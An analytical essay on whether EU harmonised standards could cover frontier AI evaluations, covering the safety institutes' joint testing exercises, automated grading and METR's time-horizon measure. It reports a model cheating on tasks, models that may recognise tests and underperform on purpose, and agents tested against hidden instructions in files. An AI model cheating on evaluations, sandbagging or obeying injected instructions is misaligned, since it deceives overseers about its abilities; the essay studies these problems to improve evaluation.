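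There is a good case for this order. Independent experts wrote the code's safety chapter in nine months, according to a statement by its chairs published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the first request to citation. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a cited standard in mid-2030. If the drafters fixed their test methods early, the standard could be obsolete by the time it was cited. A request for model standards would also compete for JTC 21's few testing experts.

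Bertuzzi stressed that waiting may leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The long drafting time is also a reason to request standards early, since each year of delay in requesting them postpones the presumption by about a year. The legislators evidently wanted the Commission to start soon. They required requests without undue delay, treated the code as a temporary substitute and told the AI Office to encourage the code's revision "in light of emerging standards".

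The standardisation reform proposed in October 2026 gives the Commission another reason to hold back. The reform would be open to other standards organisations, as The Brussels Times also reported, and this would suit AI models because much of the relevant expertise is in AI companies and specialist evaluators. But the reform may not become law before 2028, and a proposal doesn't excuse the Commission from a duty it already has.

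The Commission would do better to request standards in stages. It could start now with documentation and incident reporting, which change more slowly than test methods and resemble the procedures in EN 18286. It could also request a common format for reporting evaluations that requires companies to disclose the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools used. Tests of dangerous capabilities, which are much less certain to suit a harmonised standard, could follow in a later request. Companies would keep using the code for those tests, provided the Commission made clear that the first standard did not end their right to rely on it.

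## Government institutes test the same model together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public institutes, has come closest so far to trialling a common test for advanced AI models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set it up in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Office takes part for the EU. None of the network's exercises was an evaluation under Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, and the institutes cared more about the methods than the scores.

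| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two as general agents and two as hacking agents, all anonymised |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking; two cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
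| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one test | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | All members, with the US contributing to the cybersecurity part | All members except the US |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. They knew the test was too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to practise working together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore.

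The institutes traced the differences to two details: how much text the model could write, and how a program picked the answer out of that text. An invented problem shows how this can happen:

1. Two laboratories send the model the same question. A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?
2. The model reasons in writing. It works out that there were 96 rolls, and would next subtract 70 to get 26.
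3. The first laboratory gives the model enough tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to finish. The second has a lower limit, and the text breaks off after "96".
4. At both laboratories, a program takes the last number in the text as the answer. It records 26 at the first and 96 at the second.
5. The program compares the answer with the key and marks the model right at the first laboratory and wrong at the second.

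A complete answer can also be recorded incorrectly. If the model writes "The answer is 26, or just over 2 dozen", a program that extracts the last number records 2, while one that extracts the number after "the answer is" records 26.

The institutes found the cause by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, up 6.3 points. That rise corresponds to about 83 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, although the model's arithmetic had not changed. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, a gap probably too large to be due to chance alone. The British institute used different worked examples, which may be the reason.

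Debugging could not reconcile the results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. If the legal pass mark had been 80, then even though no institute had made a mistake, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the other two countries.

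A standard would have to specify one of these approaches. The American method is better for finding out what a model can do when skilled people use it, which matters most for dangerous abilities, while the British method is closer to what an ordinary user would see.

### An automated grader in ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore ran the main tests centrally and the other institutes checked the answers in languages they knew. Another AI model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators then did the same. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grading model and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5% or less.

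In the Japanese institute's tests, the grader missed many unacceptable answers but never flagged an acceptable one. Human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among one model's responses to 400 prompts, and the grader caught 41 of them, a sensitivity of 51%. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30, or 37%. A laboratory that relied on the grader would have reported that the first model gave unacceptable answers 10% of the time, when the annotators' figure was 20%. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

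The human labels were not entirely reliable either. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them. A French and an English annotator also judged nearly identical answers on how to disable copyright protection differently, because they disagreed about how much detail was dangerous. Vij and colleagues still attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

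Translation caused a problem that better grading can't solve. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was lawful there. Institutes may therefore have to adapt a task for different countries so that it tests the same thing in each.

The second exercise also covered cybersecurity. The UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a French test. This time the institutes agreed on the prompts in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with making the review faster than in the pilot.

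### Agents that fail safely

The third exercise tested AI agents equipped with simulated software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46% for the larger agent and 23% for the smaller one. These rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were less able to carry out those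 instructions in Farsi. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

The French institute concluded that each type of task needs its own pass rate. The institutes' own chapters show the need for clear reporting. Canada reports an overall pass rate in English of 57.1% for the larger agent, while France reports 60%, possibly because they treated tasks marked "not applicable" differently.

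Automated grading was less reliable for agents than for chat. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two models used as graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and on 36% and 41% in the worst language for each. In a typical case, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, but some graders passed it because it had not finished.

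### Which settings changed the hacking scores

The UK led the cybersecurity part of the third exercise. The British and Australian institutes and the AI Office tested two open models, known only as Model E and Model F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode, an easier set. They started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

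| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two alternatives with more guidance on reasoning | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Tools | Removal of the tool for Python programs or the one for system commands | Slightly lower scores, but far more tokens used |
| Attempts | From one to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
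| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no further successes |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; Model F changed little |

A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts or tools. The choice of tasks mattered far more than any setting. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks but 10.5% of the Cybench tasks.

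Extra attempts had little effect on the average score, but results on individual tasks often varied between attempts. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks. One laboratory might count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts worked, and another only if all ten did. Their scores would differ by 57 percentage points even if they used the same logs. The first rule suits a test of what a patient attacker could achieve, and the second suits a test of whether a company can rely on an agent.

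The result on token limits may not apply to today's stronger models. Seah and colleagues warned that a low limit could hide the abilities of more capable models, and the network now refers evaluators to British research in which higher token limits raised success rates on hacking tasks. In the invented attack on hospital networks, the provider had to defend its one-hour limit. Evidence from 2025 that more time made no difference would be weak support for that limit if the model was released in 2026.

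Settings other than temperature also affected randomness. Model F ran with two that excluded unlikely words, which may be why a higher temperature hardly affected it. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore treat the two models differently. Seah and colleagues report in their detailed analysis that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but their key findings name Model F instead. UK AISI also names Model F in its summary. The detailed results support Model E.

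Some failures came from faults in the test environment rather than from the models. A keyword search found signs of these faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A stronger model might have worked around many of these faults, but they probably lowered the scores.

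### How much agreement the exercises tested

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water check one another through ring trials, in which each measures identical samples independently. The pilot was a small ring trial, with three institutes and two tests. The later exercises were larger but did less to test whether the institutes got the same results, because the institutes divided the work. Singapore ran most of the multilingual tests itself. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan repeated the tests for only two of the ten languages, Chinese and Japanese, in slightly different computing environments. In the hacking tests, the three institutes varied different settings, so their results are more complementary than useful as checks on one another.

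In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating answers to writing ten fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues use the AI Office as their example of an institution that ran tests designed by others. That was useful experience for a regulator, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes it as a contribution of "deep technical expertise". But the AI Office may one day have to judge whether a company designed its own test properly, which takes a different skill.

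As of November 2026, the network had not published a fourth exercise, but Singapore and South Korea, both members, had followed up on the third. They tested whether agents leak data during routine work when there is no attacker, as Singapore AISI (2026) reported in June.

### The guidance that followed

The network's members have put some of these lessons into *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which is guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives its date as 24 July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

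The guidance covers procedure and record-keeping and leaves the choice of tasks to the evaluator. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting the model, the code version and all settings. They should report the uncertainty of their results and check an automated grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. They should also compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This check might have exposed Singapore's problem with GSM8K before the institutes met to compare results.

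In response to the disagreement over SQuAD2.0, the network recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find the best a model can do. This is sensible, but two careful laboratories with different aims could still report scores of 73 and 83 and both be following the advice, as long as they explained their aims.

The network also warns against tuning a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, since the prompt may then suit those questions unusually well. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. This would leave at least 260 questions for GSM8K but only eight to twelve tasks for Cybench, far too few for a precise score. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and small sets of difficult tasks will need another solution.

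Much of the network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards institute NIST on testing language models with automated benchmarks. In February, Kristen Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft was open for comment and focused on transparency, validity and reproducibility. In July the network was still citing the initial draft. NIST's text also covers procedure and reporting, and it goes further on agents than the network's guidance does.

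ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification published in 2025, applies the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. It helps companies plan and document their tests, but it doesn't set hacking tasks or a token limit.

Shared software can standardise more of the work than any of these documents. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, send questions to a model, handle errors, score the answers and save the logs. Both include many public tests. If two laboratories run the same version of a test in Inspect with the same settings, they also use the same program to extract the answers, which removes one of the two faults found in the pilot. But the user still chooses the test and can change the prompt, the limits and the grader.

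The EU's main text on the subject is still the code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning roughly that the test measures what it should and the result holds outside the laboratory. The code sets these aims but doesn't specify tasks or a step-by-step procedure.

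The biggest gap is that the network's guidance excludes the tests that matter most for systemic risk: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. In February 2026 UK AISI said that how to evaluate whole AI systems, rather than models, was an open question. After the network met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that members would work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

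## Could a frontier capability test become a harmonised standard?

The network left tests of AI agents out of its guidance, but METR, the nonprofit that wrote the example safety framework, has published a method for them. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may need only minutes, because the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the model's working time.

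METR's time horizon is as good a candidate for a harmonised standard as any frontier test. METR publishes its analysis code and results, and the time horizon measures skill at long software and hacking tasks, which is relevant to systemic risk. Most of its problems also affect other frontier tests.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

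1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. METR connects the model to software tools and adjusts the set-up on a small practice set.
3. The model attempts each task in the main set six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check any that look like cheating.
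4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model would complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon at 80% reliability would be 30 minutes, a quarter of the headline figure of two hours.

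GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it had an even chance of success on average. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks the test includes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which METR has used since January 2026. Thirty-one of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

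### How firm the numbers are

The estimates for strong models are rough because there are so few long tasks. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of about 12 hours but warns against taking it literally, partly because so many of the human completion times are guesses.

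Changing the tasks also changes the result. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. If a law had required extra safeguards above 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have needed them only under the new set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for errors in the human times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's method is thus better at measuring how fast models improve than how capable a particular model is, but a legal limit would depend on the particular model's capability.

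The unit is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's November 2026 update to its time horizon plot included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also becoming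 harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone drafting a standard.

### The method against the Commission's checklist

The Commission cites a standard only if it is coherent with EU law, clearly worded, reproducible and about the product. The time horizon easily meets the last criterion because it measures the model, not the company. The standard should also be coherent with the law, as long as its scope is narrow. Article 55 covers many kinds of systemic risk, and a time horizon on software tasks does not measure, for example, how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The annex that matches a standard to the law could limit the presumption of conformity to the abilities the test covers.

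Clear wording is harder to achieve. The formula leaves the tester no discretion, but the steps before it require judgement. METR chooses each model's scaffold, which is the program that supplies tools and manages the model's work, and then judges whether the model had enough tokens to finish. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with METR's testing software and 78 minutes with Inspect, the British institute's software. Two of the five models METR compared scored significantly better with METR's software. A tester who puts in less effort will usually record a lower score, so a company that wants a low score has a reason not to try hard.

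How a test scores cheating can affect the result far more than the scaffold does. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A standard could remove the ambiguity with a simple rule that every such attempt counts as a failure, but this would understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. For dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

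A second laboratory could repeat the calculation from METR's published data, but to repeat the test it would need the model and the tasks, some of which are private. Companies withdraw models after a year or two. When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it could re-test only some of the earlier models, partly because others were no longer available. A regulator investigating an old incident may have no model to test, so a standard would have to require the company to keep a working copy.

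### Forty-one months of progress

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, which accounts for some of the gain, but models still went from failing almost all the questions to answering most of them correctly in 22 months.

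METR's tests are going out of date even faster. It released the enlarged task set at the end of January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research also no longer distinguish between strong models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

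About 41 months, or 1,248 days, passed between the first AI standardisation request in May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026. If a time horizon doubles every D days, it grows in T days by this factor:

growth = 2^(T/D)

The answer depends heavily on which of METR's doubling times goes into the formula:

| Trend in *Time Horizon 1.1* | Doubling time | Growth in 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 83 times |
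| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 740 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 16,600 times |

The middle row is the most sensible basis for planning because it uses recent models, and Newsroom America also gives a doubling time of about four months. The row's confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, which means growth of roughly 220 to 3,200 times. The shortest doubling time covers only about two years, and METR gives no interval for it.

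In March 2023, two months before the request, the original GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on METR's current scale. Growth by a factor of 740 brings that to 43 hours, more than a working week. Drafters who had started with a test suited to GPT-4 would have finished with tasks that a current model completes almost without error. Some of this growth was easy, because it includes the range from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found nearly flat, but the test would be just as obsolete.

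Making the tasks harder at the start would not solve the problem. For a model with a time horizon of 16 hours, a test meant to last 41 months would need tasks of nearly 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on tasks that long. Tasks ten times as long as the current time horizon are more realistic, but the leading models would reach them in about 14 months. Faster drafting would help only a little. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its public enquiry to citation, and the time horizon grows about sixfold over that period.

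### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Anyone should be able to obtain a cited harmonised standard from the Commission, so hacking tasks printed in one would soon be in the training data of large models. To guard against this, METR keeps tasks private and tests models with downloadable weights only through hosting companies that retain no data.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop companies from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies already train heavily on cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning tasks, which make up most of one important range of METR's set. That range has only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's time horizon. This could happen without any intent to game the test, because companies have commercial reasons to improve at such work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*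 (2025) adds that programs can score all the tasks, and that the dominant training method works best on tasks of this kind. The gains are real, but they may not carry over to work that is harder to score.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better than it would in use or deliberately do worse. Deliberate underperformance is the concern in a time horizon test, because it would make the model appear less dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A standard could easily make the problem worse, because if every company had to use the same instructions, folders and tools, models would encounter descriptions of them in training and learn what a test looks like.

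Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with this reasoning visible. A standard could require such access, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### From a score to real harm

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This criticism applies less to METR's own measurements than to other people's projections from them, because Naam's comparison converts scores on a different index into time horizons. But METR gives reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are much tidier than ordinary work and need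 no knowledge of a particular company, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

The gap between METR's tests and real work matters less for cyberattacks than for office work. An intruder, rather like an agent in METR's tests, has a clear goal and knows at once whether the attack has succeeded. But a real network has defenders, and METR's time horizon does not measure how a model copes with them.

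METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the original time-horizon tasks all came from software or research. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Even a perfect capability test would not measure harm. When an HIV test misses an infection, a patient can become infected as a direct result. A model's capability is less directly linked to harm, which also depends on the model's safeguards and who can modify it. A model with a 40-hour time horizon and strong safeguards may be safer than one with a 10-hour time horizon that anyone can download and modify.

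### What METR could rule out about Anthropic's models

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. METR published its assessment of this claim on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

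Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. More access might have raised or lowered the reviewers' confidence.

If limited abilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, someone has to show that they are limited, and the tests are becoming less able to do so. In June, METR could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, the model covered by Anthropic's report. METR did conclude that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the model being in line with the trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable basis for expert judgement but would be a poor one for a presumption of conformity.

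### Standardising the vocabulary and the reports

A standard could specify the vocabulary and reporting of evaluations, their procedure, their content or their pass marks. Reporting is the easiest to standardise, because a rule requiring companies to disclose the number of attempts does not go out of date when models improve.

METR staff favour standards at this level. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), they contributed to STREAM, which sets out what a company should share to show that its evaluations are rigorous. STREAM has so far concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Nguyen and Fithian want anyone interpreting a time horizon to read it alongside plots that show how well the measure works. A shared definition of the time horizon would also be useful, because MIT Technology Review found that people often misread METR's plot. A common mistake is to think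 that an eight-hour time horizon means a model can work alone for eight hours.

Tamponi and colleagues argued that general standards for robustness invite superficial compliance. A standard that covers only reporting is open to the same objection, because a company could give its model an easy test and report it flawlessly. Secrecy also limits what reports reveal. When METR reviewed Anthropic's work on automated research in November 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. These are good reasons to want more than a reporting standard, but not reasons to reject one.

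### Standardising the procedure

A procedural standard would cover the steps of a test: separate practice tasks, a minimum number of attempts, enough tokens, a check for cheating and a calculation of uncertainty. The international network and NIST support common practices of this kind, but have issued theirs as guidance or a draft.

METR's change of software suggests that a test procedure can move from one set-up to another. On the new task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes with METR's software and 57 with Inspect, while o3 had 116 and 119. The difference for o3 was larger on the old tasks, which is a reason not to rely on a single comparison, but overall the software affected the results less than the tasks did.

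METR's practice also provides the best argument against putting too much detail in a standard. METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, because the one that gets the best performance from one model may hold another back. A standard that prescribed a single scaffold would make scores easier to compare but less informative about what a determined attacker could achieve. It would be better to require the tester to try several scaffolds and report the best result.

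The other objection is that formal tests are becoming a smaller part of the assessment. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. A standard for such work would have to cover what evaluators may see and whom they may question. METR staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a document on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. The Commission has already accepted requirements on organisations in EN 18286.

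### Standardising the test content

If companies choose their own tasks, they can choose ones that their models fail. Requiring common tasks prevents this, and the specification for HIV tests, which makes everyone use comparable samples, shows how useful such a requirement can be. But a fixed set of tasks in a cited standard would leak, companies would be tempted to train their models on it, and it would become obsolete, probably before the Commission had published the reference to the standard.

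The more promising idea is to keep the standard stable while a public body writes the tasks, keeps them secret and replaces them regularly. The standard would define the abilities to test, how to time people on the tasks, how many tasks must be too hard for current models and how to check for leaks. Tamponi and colleagues' proposed repository of good practice comes closest to this, although it would be open to everyone and cover high-risk systems. The EU already uses public reference laboratories to check HIV tests, and the British institute maintains testing software that METR has adopted.

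As with the repository, the legal objection is that the Commission could not review the changing tasks before citing the standard. The presumption could therefore cover only the claim that a company had carried out the evaluation properly. An institute independent of the AI Office could write the tasks, and the Commission could check each new set against the rules in the standard. This check would be much quicker than reviewing a new standard.

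Cost is a more practical objection. If the body wanted 50 new tasks of 40 hours each and paid three experts to attempt each one, the attempts would take 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, before any model had been tested. At a doubling time of 131 days, the body would have to start again in about a year. The EU could afford this, but a committee of volunteers such as JTC 21 could not.

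A body that replaced its tasks would also have to link the old scores to the new ones. When METR revised its tasks, GPT-5's score rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The body could reduce the problem by running several models on both sets of tasks and publishing the differences, as METR did, but only while those models remained available. Having a body replace the tasks is still the only way common test content could last for long.

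### Standardising the pass marks

Companies already set their own thresholds. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research and another threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to its August report, it had updated both since the previous report six months earlier. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient for the company. A common threshold would remove the temptation to choose a convenient one. The Commission accepted the principle of setting a common threshold when it required HIV tests to have a specificity of at least 99.5%.

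Experts don't yet agree on how to apply the existing thresholds for frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so a lack of access doesn't explain the disagreement. A national court would be much worse placed to decide the question.

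A maximum time horizon would also fit the law badly, because Article 55 does not limit how capable a model may be. A threshold would make more sense as a trigger for extra safeguards or outside testing, where a rough figure can be good enough, but it would soon stop being useful. If the Commission set the trigger at four times the time horizon of today's best model, the leading models would reach it in about nine months, and every new frontier model after that would set it off.
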